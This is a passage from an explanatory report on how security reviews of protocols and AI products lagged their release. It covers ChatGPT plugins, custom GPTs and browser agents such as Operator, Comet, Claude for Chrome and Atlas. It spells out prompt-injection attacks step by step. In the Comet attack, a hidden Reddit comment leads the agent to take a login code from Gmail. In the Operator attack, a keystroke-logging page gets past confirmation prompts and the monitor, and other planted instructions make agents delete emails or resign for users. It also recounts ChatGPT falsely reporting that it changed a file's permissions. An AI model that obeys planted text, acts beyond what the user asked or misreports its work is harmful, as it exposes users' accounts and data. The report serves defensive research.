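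No reviewer of that document could have found the bug, because the document was correct. In their January 2011 draft, Seggelmann and colleagues already told receivers to reject an overlong payload length, and the final text requires receivers to discard the message. It also limits the whole message to 16,384 bytes, so a claimed payload of 65,535 bytes broke two rules. OpenSSL added the faulty code on 31 December 2011, ten weeks after Gondrom's review. *The Heartbleed Bug*, a page by the security firm Codenomicon, whose engineers were among those who found the bug, calls it a programming mistake and not a design flaw.

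A stricter review could still have made the mistake less likely or less harmful. The format gives the length of the payload but not of the padding, so a programmer has to work out whether the two fit. Dettman, in *Incorrect SSL heartbeat bounds checking (not exploitable)*, asked why the designers hadn't included the padding length as well. Dettman was replying to a report that GnuTLS, another library, also got the check wrong, though harmlessly. When two teams make mistakes in the same check, the format is probably part of the cause.

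Reviewers could also have asked why ordinary TLS needed the Heartbeat extension. TLS runs over connections that can already detect a lost partner, and the extension was mainly meant to help DTLS. Durumeric and colleagues blame Heartbleed on OpenSSL's decision to include this largely unnecessary feature and switch it on by default. Website operators could turn it off only by rebuilding the software. Many had installed the vulnerable version because it was the first OpenSSL release with TLS 1.1 and 1.2, which security experts were recommending in response to the BEAST attack.

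Members of the directorate were still debating the lesson in 2019. Vincent Roca thought the security section should have warned programmers about the copied payload. Yoav Nir answered that programmers have mishandled length fields for as long as protocols have existed, and he wasn't sure what general advice to draw from that. In *Writing Security Considerations*, Dunbar (2019) reported seeing the same "nothing new" sentence in many drafts on routing and network operations, and suggested a checklist for authors.

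The 2003 guidelines support Roca, since they call for authors to discuss the risk of incorrect implementation. But a warning might not have helped, because Robin Seggelmann, who wrote the OpenSSL code, was also the extension's lead author and already knew the rule. He later said that he and the code's reviewer had both missed the check. Only a better review or test of the code could have caught the error.

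### The W3C's questionnaire

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for web browsers, already has specialist groups examine every working group's drafts for problems with accessibility, privacy, security and other shared concerns. The W3C calls this horizontal review. Authors start with its *Self-Review Questionnaire* (2021), a kind of checklist that asks, for example, what information a feature reveals to websites, why it has to reveal it, and whether it could reveal less.

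Authors must also write separate security and privacy sections before they request those two reviews, according to W3C's *security questionnaire* page. A working group has to show that it sought wide review before its draft can become a Candidate Recommendation, when the W3C formally invites companies to implement it. W3C staff can hold a draft back at that point, but browser companies often release the feature earlier, and the staff can't stop them.

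The Battery Status API shows why the W3C wanted better review questions. It let websites read a device's battery level without permission, and the W3C's 2012 specification said this had minimal impact on privacy. In 2015, Lukasz Olejnik and three colleagues showed that Firefox on Linux reported the level so precisely that sites could use it to recognise a visitor for short periods. Firefox reduced the precision that year and later removed websites' access. Olejnik later became an editor of the W3C's review questionnaire.

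Some people doubted from the start that a questionnaire would catch such flaws. Singer (2015) asked whether the questions would have exposed a well-known leak that let websites tell which links a visitor had already followed. In 2016 the self-review was still an informal request from the W3C's Technical Architecture Group. Yan Zhu suggested making it mandatory, and van Kesteren (2016) agreed.

The answers can also be very brief. In a *Self-Review Questionnaire* completed for one web feature, the answer to what information it might expose was "None", and the answer to whether it exposed the minimum necessary was "Yes". Both may be right, but an author who sincerely believes there is no problem will give the same answers as one who hasn't looked, so the questionnaire's usefulness depends on the specialists who read it.

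### Open contests

Reviewers in a contest have strong incentives to look for flaws. In December 2016, NIST invited cryptographers to submit methods that would resist quantum computers. A year later it accepted 69 submissions and published them for anyone to attack. Rival teams wanted to eliminate each other's designs, and an academic could build a reputation by breaking one. NIST made the final choice and could drop any candidate at any stage.

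Rainbow, a digital signature method, was one of seven finalists in NIST's post-quantum cryptography competition by 2020. In February 2022, Ward Beullens published an attack that recovered a secret key for its smallest version in about a weekend on a laptop. NIST advanced SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, to a fourth round of study in July 2022. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack used a 1997 theorem that nobody had thought to apply to SIKE.

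Neither method became a standard. In August 2024, NIST published the first three standards from the contest, including ML-KEM, the subject of the TLS working group's recent dispute. Both breaks came more than four years after the designs entered the contest, so the same reviewers would probably have approved both if the review had lasted only one year.

### OAuth and the mix-up attack

OAuth 2.0 had no such contest. The IETF published it in October 2012, and it soon became the usual way to give one online service limited access to a user's account at another. For example, a photo-printing site can use it to fetch someone's pictures without learning their password. The site is the client, and the service that checks the user's identity and grants access is the authorization server. After the user approves, the authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a short-lived code,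 which the client exchanges for an access token that lets it into the account.

A companion RFC with a detailed threat model for OAuth followed in January 2013, but it did not include the mix-up attack. Daniel Fett, Ralf Küsters and Guido Schmitz of the University of Trier published that attack in January 2016. They found it while trying to prove OAuth secure in a mathematical model they had built of browsers, servers and web traffic. A team at Ruhr University Bochum independently found a closely related attack.

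The attack needs a client that works with several authorization servers, one of which the attacker controls. In its simplest form it goes as follows:

1. The user chooses to connect through the attacker's server. The client records this choice and sends the browser there.
2. The attacker's server immediately redirects the browser to an honest server, using the client's public identifier at that server.
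3. The user sees the honest server's real login page and approves the request. The honest server sends the browser back to the client with a code.
4. The client's record still names the attacker's server, so the client sends the code there to exchange it.
5. The attacker now has a valid code for the user's account at the honest server. If that server doesn't require the client to prove its identity, the attacker can exchange the code for a token. Otherwise, the attacker may be able to insert the code into their own session with the client and act as the user.

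An alert user might wonder why the wrong login page appeared. In another version of the attack, the attacker changes the user's first, unencrypted request to the client. The user chose the honest server and sees the login page they expect.

The honest server behaves correctly in both versions of the attack. The attack works because the server's reply doesn't identify its sender, so the client has to infer the sender from its own records. RFC 9207, published in March 2022, adds the server's identifier to the reply. The client compares this identifier with the one it recorded and stops if they differ.

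The OAuth working group had a draft with much the same remedy in 2016 but let it lapse, so a fix that adds one field to one message took more than six years to become a standard. OAuth's designers mostly assumed that each client would have a fixed relationship with one server, and few people had reason to consider a hostile authorization server until clients began connecting to many. AI applications that connect to whatever servers their users choose have the same problem, and MCP has since adopted the RFC 9207 defence.

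### Formal analysis before the final version

Some of the same researchers later had a chance to do this work before publication. The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that develops standards for login and data sharing, maintains a stricter version of OAuth called FAPI, which open-banking schemes in the UK and Brazil use. For FAPI 2.0, the foundation's working group wrote down the protocol's security goals and the attackers it should resist, then invited Pedram Hosseyni, Küsters and Tim Würtele, at the University of Stuttgart, to analyse the draft.

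The researchers extended the web model from the OAuth work and found several kinds of attack that violated the working group's stated goals. The group changed its specifications, and the researchers then proved that the revised protocol met those goals in their model. They had no formal power to block the standard, which the foundation's members approve by vote, but the working group had asked for the analysis and was waiting for the results, which was nearly as useful.

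In early 2025 the same team disclosed another attack, which their proofs had not covered. They had found it while analysing a different OpenID standard. The attacker tricks a client into producing a proof of identity, then uses it at an honest server. The attack affected FAPI 2.0 and several older protocols.

### WPA3 and closed development

The Wi-Fi Alliance, a trade association of device makers, developed the WPA3 security standard for wireless networks without public review and began certifying products in June 2018. Ten months later, Mathy Vanhoef and Eyal Ronen published a set of attacks called Dragonblood. WPA3 is supposed to stop an attacker who records a login from testing password guesses offline. But devices converted the password into a point on an elliptic curve by trying values until one worked. The number of tries depended on the password, so an attacker who could measure the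 device's timing or memory use could rule out wrong guesses offline. Vanhoef and Ronen estimated that testing every password of eight lowercase letters would cost less than $125 in rented computing power.

Dragonblood, the 2019 paper that disclosed flaws in WPA3, argued that a more open process could have avoided them. Later events gave this some support. The Wi-Fi Alliance privately wrote guidance on preventing the attacks, and in August 2019 the same two researchers reported that following part of it could create a new leak. But secrecy is only part of the explanation. WPA3's handshake, Dragonfly, had been described in a public RFC in 2015, so outsiders could have studied it for years. It attracted far more attention once it was about to protect most of the world's home networks.

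### What early review needs, and how long it takes

The reviews that found serious design flaws before publication had clear goals to test against. FAPI 2.0's working group wrote its goals down, and NIST specified the strength it wanted from each submission. Without stated goals, reviewers first have to infer them. Whitaker and colleagues cite the login protocol for 5G phones. Researchers read hundreds of pages of standards to work out what security it was meant to provide, and they counted a concise statement of its goals among their main contributions.

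The reviewers also had a reason to do the work early, because they had been invited, wanted to defeat a rival or wanted to publish a paper. The organisation in charge was still willing to change or abandon the design. Heartbeat's reviewers had the opportunity but little incentive to spend days on a short extension that its authors described as harmless.

NIST took seven years and eight months to go from its call for submissions to its first standards. FAPI 2.0 took more than three years to go from its first draft for implementers to its final version in February 2025, and TLS 1.3 took more than four years. These periods include the design work, so review accounts for only part of them, and a directorate review adds a few weeks at most.

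Standards bodies could accept these delays partly because people already had something to use. Banks had FAPI 1.0, websites had TLS 1.2, and existing encryption will remain adequate until someone builds a large enough quantum computer. A company launching a new kind of AI interface often has no earlier version for people to use during a review.

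## ChatGPT plugins and custom GPTs, 2023 to 2024

Until OpenAI introduced plugins in March 2023, ChatGPT could only write text from its training data and the conversation so far. OpenAI tested plugins privately, released them in stages and closed them about a year later. The first systematic review of plugins came out almost exactly halfway between their release and closure.

### How ChatGPT used a plugin

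To offer a plugin, a developer needed a web API and two files that described it. The manifest gave the plugin's name, its login method, a link to its privacy policy and two descriptions, one for users and one for the model. The API specification listed the requests the API accepted, with explanations in plain English. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) reproduces simplified versions of both files for Kayak, a travel search company. The manifest's description for the model listed searches for flights, stays and rental cars, and the specification described a flight search that took details such as the origin.

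When a user switched the plugin on, OpenAI's software added the plugin's description for the model and its list of requests to the text the model read before answering. If the user asked for a cheap flight, the model used the description to determine whether Kayak could help, picked a request and filled in the details from the conversation. OpenAI's servers sent the request to Kayak's servers, and the model turned the response into an answer.

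A plugin's description and its responses were both part of the model's input, so either could contain a prompt injection. Each plugin also ran on its developer's server, where the developer could change its behaviour after OpenAI had approved it.

### Release, growth and closure

OpenAI announced plugins on 23 March 2023 in *ChatGPT plugins*, which named twelve companies with plugins ready, including Expedia, Slack and Zapier. OpenAI began admitting users and developers from a waitlist the same day, so that is the release date, although few people had access. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the wider rollout began on 12 May and reached all subscribers to the paid ChatGPT Plus plan over the following week.

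VentureBeat's *OpenAI is rolling out ChatGPT plugins to Plus subscribers* reported more than 70 third-party plugins at the time. Iqbal and colleagues collected 268 from the store on 6 June, and the store had a little more than 1,000 when it closed.

These figures don't show how many people used plugins. Simon Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about language models, wrote in June that he used OpenAI's own browsing and code tools every day but had not found a third-party plugin he kept using. One person's habits are weak evidence, but OpenAI later said it was closing plugins because users and builders had taken up custom GPTs. Millions of people may have had access to plugins without using them much.

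According to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, users could not install plugins or start new conversations with them after 19 March 2024, and existing plugin conversations ended on 9 April.

### What people knew before the launch

According to OpenAI's announcement, its staff and outside collaborators red-teamed plugins by playing the part of attackers. They found that plugins without safeguards could perform sophisticated prompt injection, send fraudulent emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse the information they received. OpenAI said it was using these findings to restrict risky behaviour and justify a gradual rollout. Its own browsing plugin, for example, could fetch web pages but not submit forms.

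OpenAI did not explain in the announcement how the testers worked or which attacks still succeeded despite the safeguards. The announcement is evidence of pre-release testing, but outsiders could not use it as a review. On the day of release, OpenAI also invited researchers to apply for access to study the risks. The TLS working group had made a similar invitation while TLS 1.3 was still a draft.

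Outsiders knew about the central weakness too. On 23 February 2023, four weeks before the announcement, Kai Greshake and colleagues posted *Not What You've Signed Up For*, which introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks planted in content that a model retrieves. They also showed that text on a web page could make Microsoft's Bing Chat try to trick the person reading the page into revealing personal information. Willison linked to that demonstration on 1 March. Reviewers could therefore have tested plugins for a known class of attack, but they did not yet know how far it would reach through this interface or what else was wrong with it.

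### The first disclosures

In May 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger added instructions to the end of a YouTube video's transcript and asked ChatGPT to summarise the video through a plugin. ChatGPT followed the added instructions. Willison's *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts* (2023), posted on 15 May, called this the first prompt injection attack on a plugin he had seen in the wild. The post appeared 53 days after plugins were announced but only three days after their wider rollout began.

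Rehberger soon showed a more serious version, in which ChatGPT used one plugin to read a web page containing planted text and then another to access the user's email. Each plugin worked as its developer intended. The danger came from having both in one conversation, so a reviewer who checked plugins one at a time would probably have missed it.

### The first systematic review

Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, of Washington University in St. Louis and the University of Washington, posted their study on 19 September 2023, 180 days after OpenAI announced plugins. They treated plugins, users and OpenAI's platform as untrusted. They started with attacks that earlier researchers had found on websites, phones and smart-home devices, and kept those that any of the three could carry out. They then looked for new attacks by working through what each could do to the others.

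To test the list, they downloaded the manifests of all 268 plugins in the store on 6 June, along with the linked API specifications and privacy policies. They read the manifests and specifications by hand and noted what each plugin did, what data it collected and whether it needed a login. If a plugin looked capable of one of the attacks, they installed it and tried the relevant feature. They continued until 31 July, adding a few newer plugins and revising the list.

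The final taxonomy has 16 attacker goals. The researchers found plugins with the relevant capability for 12 of them.

| Between | Attacker's goal | Plugins with the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Plugins and users | Manipulate the user | 37 |
| | Collect the user's data | 35 |
| | Take over the user's account on another service | 27 |
| | Take over the user's machine | 2 |
| | Refuse service to the user | 2 |
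| | Overload a plugin with requests | 1 |
| Plugins and the platform | Take over the ChatGPT session | 6 |
| | Divert or invent a plugin's responses | 1 |
| | Pollute the model's training data | 1 |
| Plugins and other plugins | Capture all requests on a topic | 14 |
| | Capture requests meant for another plugin | 12 |
| | Alter requests to another plugin | 2 |

The counts measure what plugins could do, and Iqbal and colleagues stress that these capabilities might result from a bug or careless design. One plugin for managing servers asked users to share a password or private key, and another asked for standing access to their machine. Both needed some kind of access to do their job, but a dishonest developer, or anyone who broke into the developer's systems, could have used that access to take over the user's server.

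Some plugins received more data than users might have expected. PDF Exporter, which turned conversations into documents, received login details that the researchers had typed earlier in the chat, although its privacy policy stated that it did not collect personal information. Magic, a travel plugin, instructed ChatGPT not to ask for names or email addresses. ChatGPT didn't ask, but it sent Magic the name, email address, date of birth and health problems that the user had already mentioned.

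Other findings resulted from describing plugins to ChatGPT in English. The description of AMZPRO, a plugin that helped people write Amazon listings, instructed ChatGPT to always reply in English. With AMZPRO switched on, ChatGPT answered an Urdu question in English and kept using English for the rest of the session, even if the user never called the plugin. This was harmless, but an attacker could also put malicious instructions in a tool's description, a form of prompt injection called tool poisoning.

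In its plugin description, Expedia told the model to "ALWAYS" use the plugin for any travel question. When the researchers installed it alongside two competitors, ChatGPT sent their travel questions to Expedia without asking which they preferred. Expedia was one of OpenAI's twelve launch partners, so the tactic was not limited to obscure developers.

### Plugin review at OpenAI

OpenAI checked plugins before listing them. It required encrypted connections and a confirmation step before a plugin changed a user's data, and its policy was to remove any plugin that changed after approval. But the researchers found listed plugins that appeared to break its rules. One asked users for money, although OpenAI prohibited charging, and another put instructions to ChatGPT in its responses, which OpenAI had also banned. The store also carried two pairs of duplicate plugins, each pair sharing a name and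 code but hosted by different developers.

The study's claim that a single person reviewed every plugin comes from a social media post by an OpenAI employee about having to test hundreds of plugins personally. The rule-breaking plugins are better evidence that the review was weak.

Iqbal and colleagues decided against testing the review directly by submitting a harmful plugin, because real users might have installed it. They also mounted no attacks, and they could not see what happened to data once it reached a developer's server. When one of the duplicate plugins failed to respond, they could not tell whether its owner was malicious. ChatGPT also offered links to shoes from a beauty shop that very likely sold none. The researchers suspected that the model had invented them but, for the same reason, could not rule out a fault in the shop's plugin.

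The researchers sent their findings to OpenAI before publication. OpenAI thanked them but concluded that the issues posed no security risk to the platform, and referred them to a separate channel for problems with the model. The researchers replied that the risks also affected users and plugins. OpenAI's position is partly reasonable, because a PDF exporter can't work without receiving the conversation. But that doesn't explain why an unused plugin could control the language of every reply, a problem only OpenAI could prevent. At least one plugin developer told the researchers that it had reported its own problem to OpenAI, which could have fixed it but had not.

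### A review that outlived its subject

The peer-reviewed version of *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2024) appeared on 16 October 2024, 190 days after the last plugin conversation ended. It came 393 days after the preprint, a longer period than the 383 days for which plugins existed. The preprint was early enough to be useful, but by then plugins had been open to all Plus subscribers for about four months.

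On 13 March 2024, Salt Labs, the research arm of the API security company Salt Security, described three flaws in how plugins handled logins. None involved prompt injection. Six days later, OpenAI stopped users from starting new conversations with plugins.

The first flaw was in ChatGPT itself. When a user installed a plugin that required a login, the plugin's website issued an approval code, which the user's browser passed to ChatGPT. ChatGPT didn't check that the same user had started the installation. An attacker could therefore send a victim a link containing the attacker's own approval code. When the victim opened the link, ChatGPT installed the plugin on the victim's account with the attacker's credentials. The 2012 OAuth standard had already required software to guard against this kind of forged request.

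The second flaw was in PluginLab, a toolkit for building plugins. It issued login codes without verifying who requested them, and Salt Labs showed that an attacker could exploit this to reach a victim's private code on GitHub through a plugin called AskTheCode. The third flaw affected several plugins that did not check the address they sent a user's credentials to. Salt Labs reported all three flaws privately and published its findings after OpenAI and the developers had fixed them.

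Iqbal and colleagues had considered malicious plugins that show users a fake login page, but Salt Labs' attacks worked against legitimate plugins. Reading manifests and chatting with plugins would not normally reveal a missing check in login code, so even a systematic review using those methods could miss this whole category of flaw.

### Custom GPTs

OpenAI launched custom GPTs, the successor to plugins, on 6 November 2023. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that someone has set up with their own instructions and files. Some can also browse the web, run Python code, or use "actions", which connect them to outside services. Actions have much the same structure as plugins, so the plugin study had covered an important part of the new product 48 days before its release.

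That study had recommended that platforms isolate plugins from one another and introduce a permission system like those on phones. Tao, Cheng and colleagues at Purdue University posted the first broad review of custom GPTs, *Opening A Pandora's Box*, on 31 December 2023. They still found too little separation between users' data and the GPT's, and also recommended a permission system. OpenAI had not adopted the main parts of the earlier study's advice.

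The Purdue team considered a malicious GPT, a malicious user, and the two working together. It identified five ways data could enter or leave a GPT: conversation, files, the network, code and logins. It then used STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist, to look for attacks in six categories: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying responsibility for an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

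In one demonstration, a weather GPT secretly added a row of full stops and then extra search terms to the user's question. ChatGPT displayed only the beginning of each search, so the user saw an ordinary weather question while the GPT searched for pages the attacker had chosen. In another, a grammar checker inserted an insult about the user's boss into a work email. The team also retrieved the private instructions and files of real public GPTs.

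Tao and colleagues count 26 potential attack vectors, but their summary table lists 15 kinds of attack, which come to 25 when each is counted separately for every threat model. They report that they partly or fully validated 19, but two demonstrations in the appendix failed. In one, ChatGPT's output stated that a file's permissions had been changed when they had not. In the other, a file that one user had supposedly planted for others was invisible from a second account, because each user had a separate virtual machine. The researchers respond that an attacker could still succeed by breaking out of the virtual machine, but they did not demonstrate this.

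The preprint does not mention any disclosure to OpenAI or any reply from the company. OpenAI opened its GPT Store on 10 January 2024, ten days after the preprint appeared, so it had little time to respond before the launch even if it had read the study.

The peer-reviewed version, *A Systematic Threat Modeling of LLM Applications* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), followed in June 2025 with the same totals. This time, the product was still available when the paper came out. OpenAI is only now retiring custom GPTs, with a standard date of 11 December 2026 for business customers, according to its *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*. Their replacement, which OpenAI calls "plugins", combines instructions, files and connected apps. The change will affect every ChatGPT plan, according to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*.

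### The five dates

Two of the dates for custom GPTs depend on how strictly one applies the definitions. On 20 November 2023, two weeks after the launch, Jiahao Yu and colleagues posted tests of more than 200 custom GPTs, using prompt injection to extract instructions and uploaded files. Their sample was large, but they studied only malicious users trying to extract this material, so the table treats their paper as the first disclosure and the Purdue study as the first systematic review. The Purdue team claimed in its preprint to be first, but left the claim out of the 2025 version.

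The earliest fix with a public date applies to both products. An attacker could get ChatGPT to display an image from an outside server with private data hidden in the image's web address, so that loading the image sent the data to the attacker. Willison reported on 21 December 2023 that OpenAI had begun checking whether such images were safe to display. He considered this half-baked because it did not block outside images altogether and had not yet reached the iPhone app. The flaws Salt Labs found may have been fixed earlier.

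The table treats plugins as widely adopted from the first date many people had access to them, and custom GPTs from the first date by which researchers had counted a large number of public ones.

| | ChatGPT plugins | Custom GPTs |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 23 March 2023, from a waitlist | 6 November 2023 |
| First disclosure | By 15 May 2023 | By 20 November 2023 |
| First systematic review | 19 September 2023 | 31 December 2023 |
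| Wide adoption | From 12 May 2023, when access for all Plus subscribers began | By 31 December 2023, with more than 30,000 public GPTs |
| First fix | By 21 December 2023, partial | By 21 December 2023, partial |
| Review delay | 180 days | 55 days, or 14 if the November study counts |

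## Agents that browse the web, 2024 to 2026

Browsing agents can use the same web pages people do, whereas ChatGPT plugins worked only with services whose developers had described them to the model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Perplexity and Google each released a browsing agent between October 2024 and January 2026. All four knew about prompt injection before they launched, and OpenAI and Anthropic each published attack success rates on the day they released a product. These agents are therefore the best evidence against the idea that AI companies release first and test later.

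### How a browsing agent works

A browsing agent works in a loop. Its software sends the model the user's request along with the text of the current page, a screenshot, or both. The model picks an action, such as clicking a button or typing in a box. The software carries out the action and sends the model the new page. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a model that works from screenshots and controls an on-screen mouse and keyboard.

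Many of these agents can use accounts the user has already logged in to. When someone logs in to a website, the browser stores a cookie, a small piece of data that it sends with later requests to prove who the user is. An agent inside the user's browser can reuse those cookies, so it doesn't need the user's passwords.

Agents that browse the web weaken the same-origin policy, which browsers have enforced for decades to stop one website from reading or controlling another. If a user has a malicious page and their bank's page open at the same time, the malicious page can't read the bank balance. But the user can read both pages and copy text between them, and so can an agent working for the user. An attacker who takes over the agent through prompt injection can make it copy data from one site to the other.

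Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, describe an attack in which a user opens an attacker's page containing a form, instructions to the agent, and a bank's page in an embedded frame. When the user asks for a summary, the agent reads everything on the screen, follows the instructions and types its summary, including the bank details, into the form, which automatically submits it to the attacker. The attack works only if the bank's site lets other sites embed it. A malicious advert can also use the agent to read the page around it. In browsers that give their agents this much access, the same-origin policy protects data only as well as the agent resists prompt injection.

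### Computer use and Operator

Anthropic released computer use in October 2024 as a public beta with sample code. The feature let Claude see a computer's screen, use the mouse and keyboard, and run commands. Anthropic's documentation warned about prompt injection, and researchers demonstrated it within days. *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use* (Martin, 2024) described an attack on 24 October. Johann Rehberger, who had attacked ChatGPT plugins the year before, showed in Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs* that a web page could get Claude to give an attacker remote control of its computer.

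OpenAI took longer to release its own agent. A January 2025 update to The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly planning AI agent "Operator" for January launch* (2024) attributed the delay to worries about prompt injection. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba had meanwhile criticised Anthropic for releasing its agent without proper safeguards.

OpenAI launched Operator on 23 January 2025 and published its system card the same day. OpenAI staff had first attacked a version with no safeguards, then added some and given access to outside testers in twenty countries. The testers sometimes built mock websites and emails to demonstrate attacks without doing real harm. OpenAI's threat model covered users who ask for something harmful, models that make mistakes, and hostile websites.

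To test the model against hostile websites, OpenAI collected 31 prompt injection scenarios that had worked on earlier versions. With no defences, 62% of them succeeded. Adding instructions to the prompt lowered this to 47%, and 23% succeeded against the final model. OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures and considered only one truly concerning. A separate monitor, which watches the screen and pauses the agent if it detects an attack, caught that one. In another test, the monitor missed one of 77 attacks from the testing sessions and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens.

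OpenAI also tried to limit the damage from a successful attack. Operator normally requested the user's confirmation before sending an email or completing a purchase, and it refused banking transactions. On email sites, it paused if the user stopped watching. Across 607 risky test tasks, it requested confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. At first, only subscribers to a $200-a-month plan could use Operator.

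A few weeks later, Rehberger described a way around these defences in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator*. He had noticed that Operator often asked for confirmation before submitting a form but rarely before typing, so he built a web page that sent each keystroke to his server immediately. He linked to the page from a GitHub issue, a public note about a software project, and presented it as a tool that Operator needed for the job. When he asked Operator to investigate the issue, it followed the link, opened the user's account settings on a forum, copied the private email address and typed it into his page. The same method obtained a home address and phone number from Booking.com.

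The monitor stopped some of his attempts, but he kept refining the attack, and his retries often worked. The attack stopped working about two weeks after he reported it to OpenAI.

The monitor scored highly on attacks that OpenAI's testers had already found and that OpenAI had used to adjust it. After one testing session, OpenAI raised the share of attacks the monitor caught from 79% to 99% in a day. Rehberger needed to find only one attack that the testers had missed.

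### The Comet audit and Brave's findings

Trail of Bits tested Comet in April 2025, about three months before Perplexity released it in July. The auditors wrote fake instructions for summarising a page, fake security checks, fake system messages and fake requests from the user, and combined them. In one attack, they put instructions on a page for the agent to pass an anti-abuse check by copying the text of a second page. The second page redirected to the user's Gmail inbox, so the agent copied the emails and submitted them to the attacker. On another page, the auditors posed as the user, apologised for asking about the wrong page, and authorised the agent to share personal data with the attacker's site.

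One attack included a fake warning that the agent might be shut down for poor performance. The auditors had accidentally misspelled three words in it. When they corrected the spelling, the agent recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. A blocked attack is weak evidence that a defence works, since a trivial change in wording may let the same attack succeed.

Perplexity said it had closed the gaps from the audit before launch. But on 25 July, Brave reported an attack to Perplexity that closely resembled the auditors' work. Chaikin and Sahib hid instructions behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment. When the user asked Comet to summarise the post, the assistant did the following:

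1. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and copied their email address.
2. It used that address to request a one-time login code from Perplexity.
3. It opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the code.
4. It posted the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment, which let the attacker take over the account.

Perplexity released a first fix within two days, and Brave found it incomplete the day after. A later version seemed to work, so Brave published its findings on 20 August. Brave then discovered that Perplexity still hadn't fully blocked this kind of attack.

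Brave reported another vulnerability in Comet on 1 October, which Chaikin and Sahib described in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, published on 21 October. They wrote instructions in faint blue text on a yellow background. A person would hardly notice them, but Comet extracted the text from a screenshot and acted on it. The post also described a flaw in Fellou, a smaller AI browser, which sent a page's text to its model whenever a user asked it to open the page, even if they hadn't asked for a summary. On 22 October, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Perplexity's security team called prompt injection an unsolved problem across the industry.

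Perplexity's account of the audit may still be accurate. The company could have blocked the auditors' specific attacks without fixing the underlying weakness. Chaikin and Sahib traced their first attack to Comet passing a page's text to the model without separating it from the user's request, and the auditors recommend separating the two. Perplexity might also have reintroduced the weakness by changing Comet between April and July, and neither Brave nor Trail of Bits rules this out. In either case, the auditors had warned Perplexity about attacks that use a page summary to get into Gmail. Users first read about such an attack on Comet from Brave, six months before Trail of Bits published its account.

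### Claude for Chrome and its 1,000 testers

Anthropic released its browser agent more gradually. On 26 August 2025, six days after Brave's first post, it offered Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, to 1,000 Max plan subscribers. Anthropic said in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* that it still needed to fix some vulnerabilities before a general release.

Anthropic had tested the extension on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without the new safeguards, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time. In one attack, an email that appeared to come from the user's employer contained instructions to delete messages for security reasons, and Claude deleted them without the user's confirmation. The new safeguards stopped this attack and lowered the overall rate to 11.2%. On a harder set of four attack types specific to browsers, such as form fields that people can't see, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero.

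These tests used an autonomous mode in which Claude asked for fewer confirmations, so the rates may overstate the risk under the default settings. Anthropic also blocked Claude from financial sites and let users choose which other sites it could visit.

Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and found it hard to imagine releasing such an agent without fully reliable protection. His concern is reasonable, because an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people and needs only a few of the attacks to work. But the figure came from Anthropic, which had let only 1,000 people use the extension. By the exposure measure defined earlier, 1,000 users over 100 days is 100,000 user-days. The hypothetical Interface A, which gained 100,000 users a day, reached that total on its first day.

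### Atlas and Chrome

OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a complete browser, on 21 October 2025 (Oreskovic, 2025, *OpenAI unveils its Atlas web browser in a bid to supplant Google*). Two days later, Fortune (2025) reported that several people had already posted successful attacks. One person had hidden a command in a page's buttons that changed the user's clipboard.

Atlas offered a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's accounts, and a watch mode for sensitive sites. Sahib later wrote in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI had adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas. The logged-out mode fits Brave's advice to separate agents from ordinary browsing, but watch mode can't have come from Brave, because Operator had it seven months before Brave's first post.

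In December, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described a new way to find attacks, in which OpenAI trained a language model to write prompt injections. This model could try each one on a simulated copy of the agent, read the agent's private reasoning and revise the attack, an advantage that outside attackers lack. The model found attack strategies that neither OpenAI's human testers nor outside reports had described.

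In one example, a planted email contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, it came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI retrained the agent on such attacks and gave all Atlas users the new version. It didn't publish how often the attacks succeeded, so outsiders couldn't tell how much safer Atlas had become.

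*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) set out the security design for Google's agent, auto browse, on 8 December 2025, before Google released the agent to subscribers in January 2026.

The design assumes that the main model may fall for an injection, since it has to read untrusted pages. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action before the browser carries it out. It sees only a description of the action, not the page's content, so an attacker can't address it directly. Chrome also keeps two lists of websites for each task. The agent can read the sites on one list, and can click and type only on the sites on the other. A component that never sees web content chooses the sites on both lists. If a user asks for help with a recipe, for example, a hijacked agent shouldn't be able to open their bank account.

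Restricting the agent to listed sites could contain an attack that the model has failed to resist. But Google started with a simpler version that kept only the list of sites where the agent could both read and act. Parker gave no attack rates. Google also offered outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious breaches. In *The new era of browsing*, Tabriz announced auto browse as a preview for paying subscribers in the United States. Google still calls it experimental in *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* and limits people to 20 or 200 tasks a day, depending on their plan.

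### What outside studies found in 2026

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 2026) applied a single threat model to several browsers. It divided the system into four zones: the chat, the outside servers that run the model, each website, and the rest of the internet. The researchers then looked for ways to move data between zones that should be separate.

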